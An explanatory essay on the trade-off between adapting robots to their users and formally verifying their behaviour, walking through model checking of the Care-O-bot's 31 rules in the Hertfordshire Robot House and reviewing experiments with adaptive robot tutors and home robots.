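# Adaptability and verifiability in robots: when behaviour should be fixed and checked, and when it should be learned

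## What it means for a robot to be adaptable and to be verifiable

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them under the control of software. It is adaptable if people can change what it does after the maker has released it, by choosing settings or by teaching it. It is adaptive if it changes its own behaviour after release, from data or experience. It is verifiable if a person or a tool can check that it does what its makers and users require. Engineers want robots in homes and hospitals to fit the people they serve and also to pass such checks. These aims conflict because a check covers only the robot as it was when checked, so the result may not hold after the robot changes.

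Suppose a household robot watches the kitchen for two people. Ruth is eighty-three, forgets things and cannot read a small screen. Her son Tom works nights and sleeps until three in the afternoon. The maker programmed the robot to go to the living room and make a spoken announcement whenever the fridge door has been open for five minutes. Before release, the maker showed that the announcement always follows within a minute. Ruth likes the announcements, but one wakes Tom at ten in the morning, and he tells the robot to keep quiet until three. The next day Ruth leaves the fridge open at ten, the robot stays silent, and the food spoils. The maker's evidence was sound, but it applied only to the robot as it was before Tom's instruction.

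### Behaviour, specification, verification and validation

A behaviour is something a robot does under stated conditions, such as going to the living room and speaking when the fridge has been open too long. To reason about behaviours mathematically, engineers build a model that lists the states the robot and its surroundings can be in (door open or shut, Tom asleep or awake) and the steps that lead from one state to the next. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour within such a model as a sequence of states.

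A specification is a precise statement of what the robot must do or must never do. It divides the possible sequences into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The fridge requirement, in a notation called temporal logic, looks like this:

□ ( open ⇒ ◇[0,1] told )

The square means "at every moment from now on", the arrow means "implies", and the diamond with its brackets means "at some point in the next minute". So whenever the door has been open for five minutes, an announcement must follow within one more. Without the time limit, an announcement made hours later, after the milk had spoiled, would still satisfy the formula.

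Verification is checking that a system, or a model of it, meets its specification, while validation is checking that the specification describes what people need. In *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics*, the computer scientist Michael Fisher (2019) phrases these as the questions "are we building the system right?" and "are we building the right system?" The fridge alert passed verification, but Tom's complaint is about validation.

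Writing a specification is harder than it looks because the specification must include assumptions that a human reader would make without noticing. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) gives the example of a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. A tool that builds controllers automatically from specifications will report that no such controller exists, because nothing in the specification rules out a wall that moves and hits the robot. The tool can find a solution once somebody adds the assumption that walls don't move.

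### What proof, testing and monitoring can each show

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive analysis to check every case within a model. In model checking, a program automatically explores every state the model can reach and returns a counterexample if a property fails. Theorem proving builds a step-by-step argument that the property holds. Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018), in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods*, compare the weaknesses of the two methods. Model checking can work directly on a robot's code, but the number of states tends to explode. A model with twenty yes-or-no facts has just over a million possible states, and each further fact doubles that number. Theorem proving avoids the explosion but needs a formal description in place of the code.

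A formal verification result is about a model of the system. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, discuss the "reality gap", the tendency of models to differ from the world in ways that matter. In one project they report, researchers proved that a ground robot keeps a sufficient distance from fixed and moving obstacles, with software completing 85% of the proof steps. The researchers later added monitors to detect mismatches between their model and the world.

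Testing runs the real robot, or a simulation of it, on a selection of cases. It can catch problems that no modeller thought of, and one failure is enough to refute a claim. The absence of failures is weaker evidence. If the robot gives the fridge alert correctly in 300 independent and representative trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in a hundred, at 95% confidence. Simulation makes trials easier to run, and Luckcuck and colleagues describe an encouraging case in which a crude simulation reproduced all but one of 33 bugs found in field tests of a robot. But the comparison covers only known bugs, so it leaves out any that both methods missed.

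Monitoring collects evidence while the robot is in use. A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches the robot and blocks or replaces any action that would break a stated limit. This is useful for a robot that changes, because the monitor can stay the same while the rest of the software varies. As Farrell and colleagues point out, engineers then need to verify only the monitor.

That saving depends on several conditions. Somebody has to list the unsafe situations beforehand, which Luckcuck and colleagues consider extremely difficult to do comprehensively. The monitor has to perceive those situations, and Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, observe that the traditional theory assumes accurate perception, which faulty sensors do not provide. The robot also needs a safe alternative action. Stopping is the usual choice,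 but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that stopping can itself be dangerous when a robot is balancing or holding a load. Monitors are better at preventing actions than at supplying missing ones. A monitor could easily stop the household robot from speaking while Tom sleeps, but to make sure that Ruth hears about the fridge, it would need its own way of alerting her.

Each kind of evidence rests on assumptions, so it helps to record them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that makers tie each safety claim to its evidence and to the conditions under which that evidence holds, then monitor whether those conditions persist. Experience from the robot's use in the home could then strengthen or overturn the original claim.

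### Five arrangements that people often confuse

Words like "smart" and "learning" cover several quite different designs. The table shows how each might handle the kitchen.

| Arrangement | Example in Ruth and Tom's kitchen | What can change after release | What the maker can check before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The robot always speaks after five minutes | Nothing in the program | The whole program |
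| Settings a user chooses | Tom picks quiet hours from a menu | The choice among options that the maker wrote | Every combination of options, if there are few enough |
| Rules a user teaches | Ruth adds a reminder about her tablets when she opens the fridge at night | The set of rules | The teaching system and its limits, but not each future rule |
| A model trained and then frozen | A network recognises an open door in camera images | Nothing in the network | The finished network, as far as the tools can cope |
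| A model that goes on learning | A network adjusts when to speak according to who responds | The network's numerical parameters | The starting network and the procedure for accepting updates |

A robot that learned its behaviour may no longer be learning. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of humanoid robots typically train a policy (the function, often a neural network, that turns what a robot senses into what it does) before release and then freeze it. The paper counts a robot as changing itself only if the change comes from the robot's own experience or from human feedback, the change lasts, and the robot has some mechanism for starting the process.

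On their account, even a robot that meets these conditions does not change continuously. Its policy stays constant while the robot acts in a fast loop, over milliseconds to seconds, and is updated in a slower loop, over hours to months. This helps verification because it leaves an interval between proposing a change and putting it into service. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, require new network parameters to be validated in that interval, before release to a robot.

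A robot's behaviour can still change when its model is frozen. Gao and colleagues note that a robot can store records or skills in a memory and use them later without changing the model's parameters. If the household robot writes down that Tom dislikes noise and consults the note every morning, it will behave differently even though its network is the same. Anyone checking the robot would have to treat the memory as part of what changed.

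Fixed rules stay the same for long enough to be checked, but a maker can still ship a program that nobody has examined closely. Luckcuck and colleagues mention robot navigation algorithms that can't be used in safety-critical settings because nobody has verified them. Testing can also be incomplete when a robot has configurable options. Ten on-or-off options give 1,024 versions of the robot, and a maker who tests only the default has tested one of them.

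Fisher draws a related distinction between automatic, adaptive and autonomous systems, based on how they decide. An automatic system carries out prescribed activities, with any options generally fixed in advance. An adaptive system improves its performance through feedback from its environment. Fisher's example is a feedback controller, such as one that adjusts motor power to hold a steady speed. This use of "adaptive" is wider than the one this section began with, since the controller's program may never change. An autonomous system decides according to its internal motivations and its beliefs about its situation at the moment of decision. Its program need not change either. A robot could choose its own route around the house every morning using rules that nobody has altered since it left the factory.

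### Why change after release makes verification harder

Before Tom's instruction, the maker had proved that every sequence of states the original program, P, can produce in the model of the house, E, satisfies the specification, φ. After the instruction, the robot in the kitchen runs a different program, P′, which the proof does not cover. P′ may well satisfy φ too, but somebody has to show that it does. The 300 clean trials were also trials of P, so the count for P′ starts at zero unless there is a good argument that the change could not have affected the alert. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* states the general rule that nobody may presume that evidence about one configuration still holds after a material change. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have also had to consider which changes are material.

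The reachable states also differ. Every morning, P′ can reach a state in which the door has been open for ten minutes and the robot has made no announcement, which was impossible under P. Changes also interact. If Ruth later teaches the robot to stay out of the living room when she has visitors, the alert fails in the afternoon too, although her rule was sensible and had nothing to do with fridges. A taught rule can at least be inspected, whereas an update to a neural network may change thousands of parameters at once. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns that a net gain can hide failures on cases that the previous version solved. A robot that goes from 90 to 95 successes on 100 tasks may have gained ten and lost five, and the fridge alert could be among the five it lost.

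The specification φ can also differ between people and change over time. For Ruth, "told" has to mean speech, but for Tom it could mean a message on his phone. At ten in the morning Ruth's specification requires a sound and Tom's forbids one, so if both are at home, and any sound loud enough for Ruth would wake Tom, no program can satisfy both. Someone has to decide whose need comes first, and verification cannot settle that. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a mobility aid for children with disabilities, for whom the right type, amount and frequency of help change as their skills develop. The aid could pass every check against last year's specification and still give a child the wrong help.

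So the check has to be repeated, possibly many times, and in worse conditions, because Tom has just woken up and doesn't have the engineers, tools and months that the maker had. Abeywickrama and colleagues explain that conventional processes assume requirements are complete and fixed before a system goes into operation. They call for standards that allow certification to continue while the system runs, and consider design-time checks only a partial solution for systems that learn.

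A robot that has adapted well still needs to be checked. *Towards Safe World Models (2026)* states that successful adaptation "is not evidence that safety survived the update". It recommends testing each proposed change on a frozen set of scenarios, introducing it gradually and keeping an earlier version to which the operator can return. Returning to an earlier version does not always work for a robot, however, because replacing a gripper can invalidate a behaviour that no software rollback restores, as *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* points out. Robots with fixed programs have the same problem, since their bodies wear and their sensors drift.

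### How researchers describe the tension

Luckcuck and colleagues examined 63 papers on formal specification and verification for autonomous robots, published between 2007 and 2018. They describe a trade-off between safety and usability, because a robot can be made so restrictive that nobody can use it. They also cite an earlier survey of systems that adapt themselves, which found no standard tools for formal modelling and verification. In that survey, 40% of the studies used formal modelling or validation tools.

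The 2026 survey by Manganaris and colleagues of robots that run on neural networks describes a "struggle" to balance formality (the strength of the guarantees) against versatility (how complex a specification, policy and system a method can handle). Methods that reduce the world to a finite set of states give strong guarantees for very rich specifications, but they assume that this model is faithful, which is unrealistic in most cases. Methods that calculate which states a robot could reach scale better, though many of their demonstrations involve small simulated systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars. Run-time monitoring gives weaker guarantees but already works on real robot arms. Many verification tools still accept only fairly simple networks, while leading robot policies use transformers and diffusion models, which are far more complex. Manganaris and colleagues expect progress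 to come partly from accepting somewhat weaker guarantees so that methods can scale.

Their trade-off is mostly about complexity, which is a different problem from change. A frozen transformer never changes, but it may still be too complex for the available tools to verify. Ten short rules that Ruth rewrites every week may be simple enough for a model checker to check again each time. When a maker reports that a robot is hard to verify because it "uses learning", the problem could be complexity or change. Freezing the model means the maker doesn't have to repeat a check after every update, but the network is still just as hard to analyse.

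## A care robot with 31 fixed behaviours, checked exhaustively

Ruth and Tom's fridge alert is a simplified version of a real one. The University of Hertfordshire runs the Robot House, an ordinary three-bedroom house near Hatfield where researchers study how people live with robots. More than 50 sensors detect events such as someone opening the fridge, flushing the toilet or sitting down on the sofa. One robot there is the Care-O-bot, which the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA developed as a kind of robot butler, with a gripper arm, a tray, coloured lights and a synthesised voice. A database of 31 default behaviours determines what it does. Webster, Dixon and colleagues made an early attempt to verify those behaviours in *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant* (2014). Later that year, Dixon, Webster and colleagues checked them again in *The fridge door is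 open* (2014), using a model that includes how the behaviours compete with each other.

The rules stay the same while the robot runs, and there are few enough of them to model in full. This makes the robot about as easy to verify as a home robot could be. Verification doesn't show whether 31 behaviours are enough for the person living with it.

### How the robot chooses what to do

Each behaviour has preconditions, which must hold before it can start, and a list of actions. It also has a priority from 0 to 90 and a flag for whether another behaviour may interrupt it.

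The fridge alert has two preconditions: the door has been open for more than 30 seconds, and the robot has not already alerted the user. If both hold and nothing more important is waiting, the robot does the following:

1. It turns its lights yellow, to show that it is moving.
2. It goes to the living room.
3. It turns its lights white.
4. It says "The fridge door is open!"
5. It cancels any standing goals to go to the charger, the table or the sofa.
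6. It offers the user a choice on its screen between sending it to the kitchen and leaving it where it is.
7. It records that it has alerted the user, so that the same alert does not start again straight away.

The robot performs one behaviour at a time. If several could start, the one with the highest priority runs first, and the random order in which the software loaded the behaviours settles any tie. Checking the doorbell has priority 80, answering it 70, the fridge alert 60, the five o'clock medicine reminder 50, a trip to the kitchen 40 and an invitation to watch television 30.

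A behaviour normally runs to the end, but if it is flagged as interruptible, the robot abandons it as soon as the preconditions of a higher-priority behaviour hold. The medicine reminder has this flag and the fridge alert does not, so the fridge alert can interrupt a reminder to take medicine. The designers may have had a good reason for this. If they didn't, model checking would reveal the mistake only if somebody had written a specification that covered it.

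### Turning the rules into a model

Dixon and colleagues translated the database by hand into input for NuSMV, a model checker. Their model has variables for the sensor readings, the robot's location, its lights and speech, the selected behaviour and the current step. One possible state is "fridge open, doorbell silent, robot in the kitchen, fridge alert selected, no steps done". They reproduced the priorities by listing the behaviours from highest to lowest, so that NuSMV selects the first one whose preconditions hold.

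The robot's variables change only according to its rules, but the sensor readings can change freely. At any step the doorbell may start or stop ringing, and someone may open or shut the fridge. Most states therefore have several possible successors, and NuSMV has to cover all of them. The model has 130,593 reachable states.

A program can check everything a robot might do, even if the robot could run forever. The number of states is finite, so any endless run must return to a state it has already passed through. To refute the claim that an announcement will eventually come, the checker only needs to find a route into a loop of states where the announcement never happens. If an exhaustive search finds no such loop, the claim holds for every possible run.

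To keep the model small, Dixon and colleagues removed delays and time conditions of a minute or less. For example, the model omits the 30-second wait before the fridge alert and includes only whether the door is open or shut. A 60-minute timer limits how often the robot suggests watching television. The model gives this timer five possible values: 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 minutes.

### What the seven checks found

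An obvious requirement is that the robot should tell the user about an open fridge. Dixon and colleagues' formula for it amounts to this:

□ ( ( open ∧ ¬alerted ) ⇒ ◇ ( in living room ∧ ◇ announced ) )

∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and a diamond without brackets means "at some point in the future", with no deadline. So whenever the door is open and the robot has not yet alerted the user, the robot must eventually be in the living room and, then or later, make the announcement.

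Dixon and colleagues expected this property to be false, because a higher-priority behaviour could run in place of the alert. For example, the doorbell might ring just as the fridge alert is about to start. If somebody shuts the fridge while the robot answers the door, and never leaves it open again, the robot never gives the alert. One such run makes the property false.

That run would be acceptable. There may be worse ones, in which the fridge stays open while the robot handles one urgent matter after another, but a result of "false" doesn't distinguish between the two. A counterexample would help, although Dixon and colleagues switched counterexamples off for the timed checks they report. Engineers could also make the requirement more realistic by assuming that the door stays open and that more urgent behaviours eventually stop. The warehouse robot needed a similar assumption about walls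 that don't move.

Dixon and colleagues instead tried a version that assumes the robot has already selected the fridge alert. They expected this one to be true because nothing can interrupt the alert once it has begun. The table gives the results for all seven properties.

| Property | Result | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| If the fridge is open and the robot has not alerted the user, it eventually goes to the living room and then makes the announcement | False | 11.1 |
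| The same, if the robot has also selected the fridge alert | True | 12.3 |
| If the user sends the robot to the kitchen from its screen, it eventually gets there | False | 7.7 |
| The same, if the robot also selects the trip to the kitchen | False | 9.3 |
| If someone is on the sofa, the television is on and the goal of watching television has been false for an hour, the robot eventually goes to the sofa and suggests watching together | False | 11.6 |
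| If the robot starts to raise its tray, the tray goes up and the robot then records that it is up | True | 6.4 |
| If the conditions for the fridge alert arise while the robot is carrying out the trip to the kitchen, and its tray is not moving, it abandons the trip at the next step | True | 6.9 |

All seven results matched what Dixon and colleagues expected. The checks took 65 seconds in total on a desktop computer with 4 GB of memory.

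The fridge and kitchen properties show how much can depend on one flag in the database. Once the robot selects the fridge alert, it is guaranteed to finish it, but the trip to the kitchen has no such guarantee because it is interruptible. If a programmer set the fridge alert's flag wrongly, repeating the check could expose the error in seconds. The guarantee is still probably narrower than Ruth would like, because the maker could tell her that the robot will finish the alert if it starts, but not that an open fridge will always make it start.

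### How the proof depends on the model of the person

Webster and colleagues had earlier obtained much more reassuring results from the same published database of 31 rules. They wrote their model in Brahms, a language for modelling how people and machines work together, and translated it automatically for another model checker, SPIN. The model covers noon to six o'clock, during which the person can watch television, go to the living room or the kitchen, send the robot to either room, or do nothing. The model satisfied all four properties they checked. The robot goes to the kitchen when told to, goes to the sofa when told to, offers to watch television at the right time, and registers at five o'clock that medicine is due.

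Dixon and colleagues could not prove any of those four properties in their model, and the kitchen and television requirements in the table above are false. In the earlier model, the doorbell never rang and only the person was unpredictable, so no two behaviours could have their preconditions met at once. That model also left out priorities and interruptions, which matter when behaviours compete. In Dixon and colleagues' model, the sensors can change freely, so the robot could set out for the kitchen and then abandon the trip because of the fridge.

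Both results are correct. The robot always goes to the kitchen when told to, provided nothing else in the house ever requires its attention. A reader who saw only the word "verified" would not know about that condition.

A property can also demand less than the requirement it is based on. Webster and colleagues derived their medicine property from the requirement that the robot should remind the person at the right time. But the formula only requires the robot to register that the medicine is due, so a robot that did this and then said nothing would satisfy it.

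In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015) then tested whether a more realistic model of the person would change the results. They extended the original scenario to nine in the evening and added data from someone who lived in the Robot House for about four and a half days. The house's software inferred the person's activities from sensor data and recorded 569 entries, such as getting into bed at 11:03 one night and out at 5:25 the next morning. The researchers used this log to build three more models.

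| Model of the person | Reachable states | Time per property (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses among the original 6 options | 302,160 to 576,317 | 10 to 18 |
| Repeats the first 21 hours of the log exactly | 45,272 to 114,501 | 3 to 8 |
| Chooses among 26 activities, one at a time | 1.1 to 1.3 million | 104 to 111 |
| Chooses among 133 combinations of overlapping activities | 4.2 to 4.6 million | 848 to 872 |

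The replay stops at 21 hours because SPIN could not handle a longer part of the log. The 133 combinations were necessary because people do several things at once, such as sitting in the dining area, having a meal and taking medicine.

All four properties held in every model. Webster and colleagues argue that each model adds some assurance and that together they add more. That seems right, but the models share weaknesses. The new activities all come from one person's log, and every model assumes perfectly accurate sensors. Giving the person 133 options instead of six did not change the results, but the results no longer held when Dixon and colleagues let sensors change independently and included priorities. A very detailed model can therefore still omit the one feature that would make a property fail.

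### How quickly the states multiply

It would be natural to respond by modelling everything, but the number of states grows too fast. Suppose that Dixon and colleagues had added ten more yes-or-no variables, such as whether the kettle is on or a window is open. If these were independent of each other and of everything else, they would multiply the number of states by 2¹⁰, or 1,024:

130,593 × 1,024 = 133,727,232

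That is about 134 million states. The increase would be smaller if some combinations could never happen, as with a fridge door and the light inside the fridge. The Robot House has 59 sensors in total. Even if each reported only yes or no, they alone would have 2⁵⁹ possible combinations, more than 500 quadrillion.

The effect on running time is harder to predict. If time grew in proportion to the number of states, the 12.3-second fridge check would take three and a half hours with ten more variables and about five months with twenty. NuSMV may do better than that because it can represent large sets of states compactly. SPIN did worse in the work by Webster and colleagues. When the person's options increased from 6 to 133, SPIN needed about 15 times as many states to check the kitchen property but took 88 times as long, 872 seconds instead of 9.9.

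Finer timing would also enlarge the model. Measuring the television timer in five-minute steps would require 13 values instead of five, and measuring it in seconds would require 3,601. Timing this one behaviour to the second could make the whole model up to 720 times larger.

The number of states is also a poor measure of how much a proof covers. The first Brahms model had at least 652,573 states, about five times as many as the NuSMV model, although it allowed for far fewer situations. Dixon and colleagues attribute the difference partly to constructs in Brahms that the Care-O-bot rules did not need. Their hand-written model omitted these, which left room to model a less predictable house.

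### Automating the translation

Dixon and colleagues describe writing the NuSMV model by hand as time-consuming and potentially error-prone. Somebody would also have to revise the model whenever the rules changed. The Hertfordshire researchers did change the rules, removing old behaviours and adding new ones as their studies progressed, so the robot's behaviour was fixed only between edits to the database.

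*CRutoN* (Gainer, Dixon and colleagues, 2017) presents software that automatically translates the robot's rules into NuSMV input. An earlier undergraduate dissertation by Gainer, *Verification for a Robotic Assistant*, explains how it works. The software converts the database text into an orderly list of variables and behaviours, then converts that list into a model. The text had no fixed grammar. For example, "Turn light on" and "move tray on" are worded differently, although both set something to a new value. When a new wording appears, the user writes a short rule that describes it and identifies the words that matter. If the software finds more than one possible reading, it prompts the user to choose.

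The dissertation also shows how a translation can go wrong. The robot's rules had no formal specification, so Gainer had to work out their meaning by studying them and writing to the Hertfordshire researchers. The database also contained spelling errors. If a translator treated a misspelt name as a new variable, the model would no longer match the robot, and a proof about the model might not apply to the robot. CRutoN therefore looks for similar names and either matches them automatically or asks the user. Automatic matching could confuse names like "checkBell" and "unCheckBell", which are both in the database but refer to different behaviours.

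CRutoN can restore some of the timing that the hand-written model left out. The user decides how many seconds each step of the model represents. A counter tracks how long the fridge has been open and resets when the door shuts. Smaller steps give more accurate timing but more states, so the user still has to decide what to leave out.

Even with automatic translation, the model checker examines a translation of the database, while the robot runs the database itself. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) reduces that difference for robots that use behaviour trees, a common way to organise tasks into a branching structure. Its tool turns the tree into a formal model that engineers can check offline and also connect to the robot's sensors and actions, so the robot runs the same model they check. Tools like these make it easier to repeat a check after every edit,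 which matters more if users can teach the robot new rules.

### What the proof leaves out

These results all concern the robot's high-level decisions. In the talk *Verifying Autonomous Robots*, Dixon (2020) explains that this approach assumes the layer that makes decisions is separate from the layer that controls movement, and that it verifies only the decisions. In the fridge model, the step after the yellow light sets the robot's location to "living room", and there is no state in which a chair blocks the corridor. CRutoN makes the same simplification, treating every action as either complete or not done at all.

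If an engineer added a variable for a blocked corridor, the fridge property that had been verified would probably become false, because the robot might select the alert and never arrive. The engineer could then prove a weaker property, that the robot completes the alert if the route is clear, but would need other evidence, such as trials in real houses, to establish how often the route is clear.

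Perception and physical faults raise the same difficulty. If the fridge sensor sticks at "shut", the alert never starts, and the formula does not apply because the robot registers the door as shut. The proof about the tray relies on a variable that represents the physical tray, so it would still hold for the model if a jammed motor kept the real tray down. The property also sets no deadline for the announcement.

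*Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) observes that most formal verification in robotics concentrates on the robot and its internal structure. Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, explain why it is hard to include the human. A guarantee about an interaction depends on assumptions about what the person will do, and it no longer holds if the person does something else. As people get used to a machine, they become less careful around it and cut corners, and they may give it less input as they come to trust it. Their abilities also vary from morning to evening and over months.

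A model based on one person's routine can support more reassuring proofs, but they may stop applying when the routine changes, even if the robot's program stays the same. Dixon and colleagues instead let the sensors change freely, which allows for any pattern of opening and shutting the fridge, including patterns nobody has observed. Fewer useful properties hold in such a model, but those that do are less likely to depend on the person's habits.

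Even if the check lets the sensors take any value, it doesn't cover what a person does after the robot speaks. If Ruth has heard the announcement so often that she no longer gets up, the robot can satisfy the fridge property every day while her food spoils.

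## Whether robots that adapt to their users are more useful

Ruth may eventually stop getting up when the robot announces an open fridge. A joke might work better, or a flashing light, but if none of the Care-O-bot's 31 behaviours suits her, an engineer has to edit the database. People who favour adaptable and adaptive robots generalise from cases like hers:

1. People who use the same robot need different things from it.
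2. Each person's needs change over time.
3. Designers cannot list all of these needs before release.
4. People abandon a robot that does not fit their needs.

A robot with a small, fixed set of behaviours will therefore be of limited use to many people, and some will stop using it.

That conclusion does not yet favour an adaptive robot, because a robot can adapt badly. If Ruth doesn't respond to announcements, for example, the robot might infer that she wants fewer of them, when in fact she needs louder ones. The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that robots which adapt serve their users better in practice than robots which don't. Most of the available experiments test this premise. They usually involve tutoring robots, because testing users before and after the lessons gives researchers a simple measure of how useful the robot was.

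### Choosing lessons for each learner

Leyzberg, Spaulding and Scassellati (2014), in *Personalizing robot tutors to individuals' learning differences*, ran an experiment that separates the effect of adaptation from most other explanations for participants' improvement. Their 80 participants solved nonograms, puzzles in which numbers beside a grid indicate which squares to shade. Yale Scientific's *Good Morning, Mr. Keepon* describes the procedure. Each participant worked through four puzzles beside Keepon, a small robot shaped like a snowman. In two groups, the robot assessed the participant's skills and ordered its lessons to match, using a different assessment method in each. A third group received lessons in random order, and a fourth received none. The fourth puzzle was the first one turned 90 degrees, so the difficulty stayed the same and the researchers could measure how much faster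 each person had become.

Keepon was in the room with everybody, and the people who got random lessons had a tutor to themselves too. Neither the novelty of a robot nor individual attention can therefore explain why personalised lessons worked better than random ones. Participants with personalised lessons solved three of the four puzzles significantly faster than the control groups, and their improvement was about one standard deviation greater. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person with personalised lessons did better than about 84% of the controls. (The paper's abstract puts this at the 68th percentile, apparently by mistake. About 68% of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of the mean, on either side.)

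A calculation shows why the order of lessons could matter so much. Suppose a robot has ten lessons, each teaching a different skill, and time to give three. If a participant lacks three of the skills, three lessons chosen at random will include 0.9 of the needed ones on average, while a perfect assessment would find all three. If the participant lacks nine, random choice will include 2.7 needed lessons on average, so personalisation can add at most 0.3. The benefit therefore depends on how much people differ and on whether the robot can detect the difference.

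The experiment included no human tutor, so it does not show that the robot was comparable to one, as Yale Scientific suggests. Yale Scientific bases the comparison on human tutors improving performance by one to two standard deviations, but the figure of two comes from comparing individual tuition with classroom teaching, not with random lessons, the baseline in this experiment.

Gordon and Breazeal (2015), in *Bayesian Active Learning-Based Robot Tutor for Children's Word-Reading Skills*, also compared tailored tuition with random tuition. Their robot estimated which words a child could read and chose its teaching accordingly. The children were aged four to eight and began with very different reading skills. With tailored tuition, the amount a child learned did not depend on age or initial skill. This supports the first and fifth premises, because a single list of words would have been too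 easy for some children and too hard for others.

Some tutors also adapt to the learner's mood. Ramachandran, Sebo and Scassellati, in *Personalized Robot Tutoring using the Assistive Tutor POMDP (AT-POMDP)*, designed a robot that chooses what kind of help to give based on how well the student knows the material and how engaged the student seems. A POMDP is a mathematical model for making decisions when the true situation is partly hidden. The tutor cannot observe the student's knowledge or engagement directly, so it estimates how likely the student is to understand fractions, for example, or to be bored, and revises these probabilities as the student answers. Ramachandran and colleagues derived the model's parameters from an earlier tutoring study. The program can stay the same for every student while the probabilities it uses change.

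### A sociable robot that may not have taught more

Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme (2015), in *The Robot Who Tried Too Hard*, had expected a more sociable and adaptive tutor to produce more learning. They divided 45 children aged seven and eight into four groups of roughly equal ability:

- Eleven practised division on a touchscreen, without lessons.
- Eleven received lessons on division and prime numbers through the screen's speakers.
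- Eleven heard the same lessons from a Nao, a small humanoid robot, which avoided looking at them and gestured at the wrong moments.
- Twelve had a Nao that looked at them, used their names, gave them extra practice on the divisions they had got wrong and reminded them of the lesson after a mistake.

On a 12-question test about prime numbers, children with the unsociable robot gained 2.2 marks on average and children with the sociable robot gained 1.3. Only the first gain was statistically significant. Other researchers cite the experiment as evidence that social behaviour can hamper learning, and the paper's subtitle suggests the same.

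But a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other do not show that the groups differ significantly, and Kennedy and colleagues report no direct test of the difference. Their published figures imply a gap of about 0.85 marks in favour of the unsociable robot. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 marks in favour of the sociable robot to 3.3 marks in favour of the unsociable one, so the results are compatible with either robot being the better teacher. Children who used the screen alone gained 1.5 marks. The only significant difference in learning between conditions was between having lessons and not having them. Division scores rose by 14.7 percentage points with lessons, which were the same for every child, and by 5.4 without them.

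Even a clear result would have been weak evidence about adaptation, because the two robots differed in gaze, gestures, phrasing and choice of practice all at once. Kennedy and colleagues had modelled the sociable robot on a human tutor and considered these features inseparable. The closest thing to a test of the adaptive part is the second round of division practice, in which the sociable robot's pupils got 82% right and the other robot's pupils 85%. That difference was not significant either, and the comparison is slightly unfair to the sociable robot, which was designed to give children more of the problems they found hard.

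During the lesson on prime numbers, the children looked at the sociable robot for 27 seconds in every minute and at the unsociable one for 17, although the worked examples were on the screen. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the robot's social behaviour distracted the children, and that the effect might fade as the novelty wore off.

A later experiment, *Social Robot Tutoring for Child Second Language Learning* (Kennedy et al., 2016), varied only how sociable the robot's speech was. Children noticed the difference but learned equally well from both versions. The two experiments give designers reason to doubt that friendliness will improve learning, but little reason to doubt the benefit of choosing the right lesson, which Leyzberg and colleagues tested.

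### A month at home with autistic children

A robot that interests people for an hour might bore them within a week, so single-session experiments can't settle whether adaptation is useful at home. *Improving social skills in children with ASD* (Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues, 2018) studied a robot placed for a month in the homes of 12 autistic children aged six to twelve. The robot demonstrated social skills and adjusted the difficulty of its activities to each child's past performance. The children stayed engaged throughout and improved at joint attention (attending to the same thing as another person) with adults when the robot was absent. Caregivers reported that the children needed less prompting and communicated more.

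The children's improvement when the robot was absent matters because a child can get better at a game with a machine without getting better at dealing with people. But the study cannot show how much of the benefit came from adaptation. *Social and Emotional Skills Training with Embodied Moxie*, a paper about another social robot, describes the study's design as within-subject, meaning that the researchers compared each child with the same child at a different time, and says that a caregiver took part in the training. A month of regular practice with a caregiver could have helped even if the difficulty had never changed. To isolate the effect of adaptation, researchers would need a second group whose robot ran the same activities with a fixed schedule of difficulty.

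*Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot* (Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2019) also describes a robot that personalised its behaviour in the homes of autistic children. MIT Technology Review reports that in in-home research by Maja Matarić, a co-author of the paper, a behavioural therapist evaluated each child's social skills before and after the intervention. A therapist's assessment is better evidence than a parent's impression, but a before-and-after comparison still can't separate the effect of the robot's adaptation from the effects of everything else that happened in between.

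Robots may also help children for reasons other than adaptation, such as their physical presence and the affection children feel for them. *ABii at School* (Chen, Daughrity and colleagues, 2025), a long-term study of a commercial learning robot in schools, mentions growing evidence that physically present robots can improve young children's engagement and learning. In a two-month study of 34 preschool children, whose robot personalised its responses, the children began hugging the robot, the researcher Goren Gordon told Neuroscience News (*Social Robot Helps Kids Learn Through Personalized Interactions*), though children may also hug a robot that never adapts.

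### Why people stop using home robots

If the fourth premise is right, people will abandon robots that don't fit their needs. In *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017), De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk put 70 robots in people's homes for six months, then used questionnaires and interviews to find out why some people refused or abandoned them. They concluded that people take up a robot only if it is enjoyable and easy to use, and keep it only if it does something relevant to their lives. In *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (2017), the same researchers analysed 97 interviews and described acceptance as a phased process in which people's views change as they gain experience.

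This supports the premise that people abandon robots that suit them poorly. But no household received a more adaptive version of the robot for comparison, so the study cannot show that adaptation would have kept it in use. One well-chosen fixed function could also make a robot more relevant.

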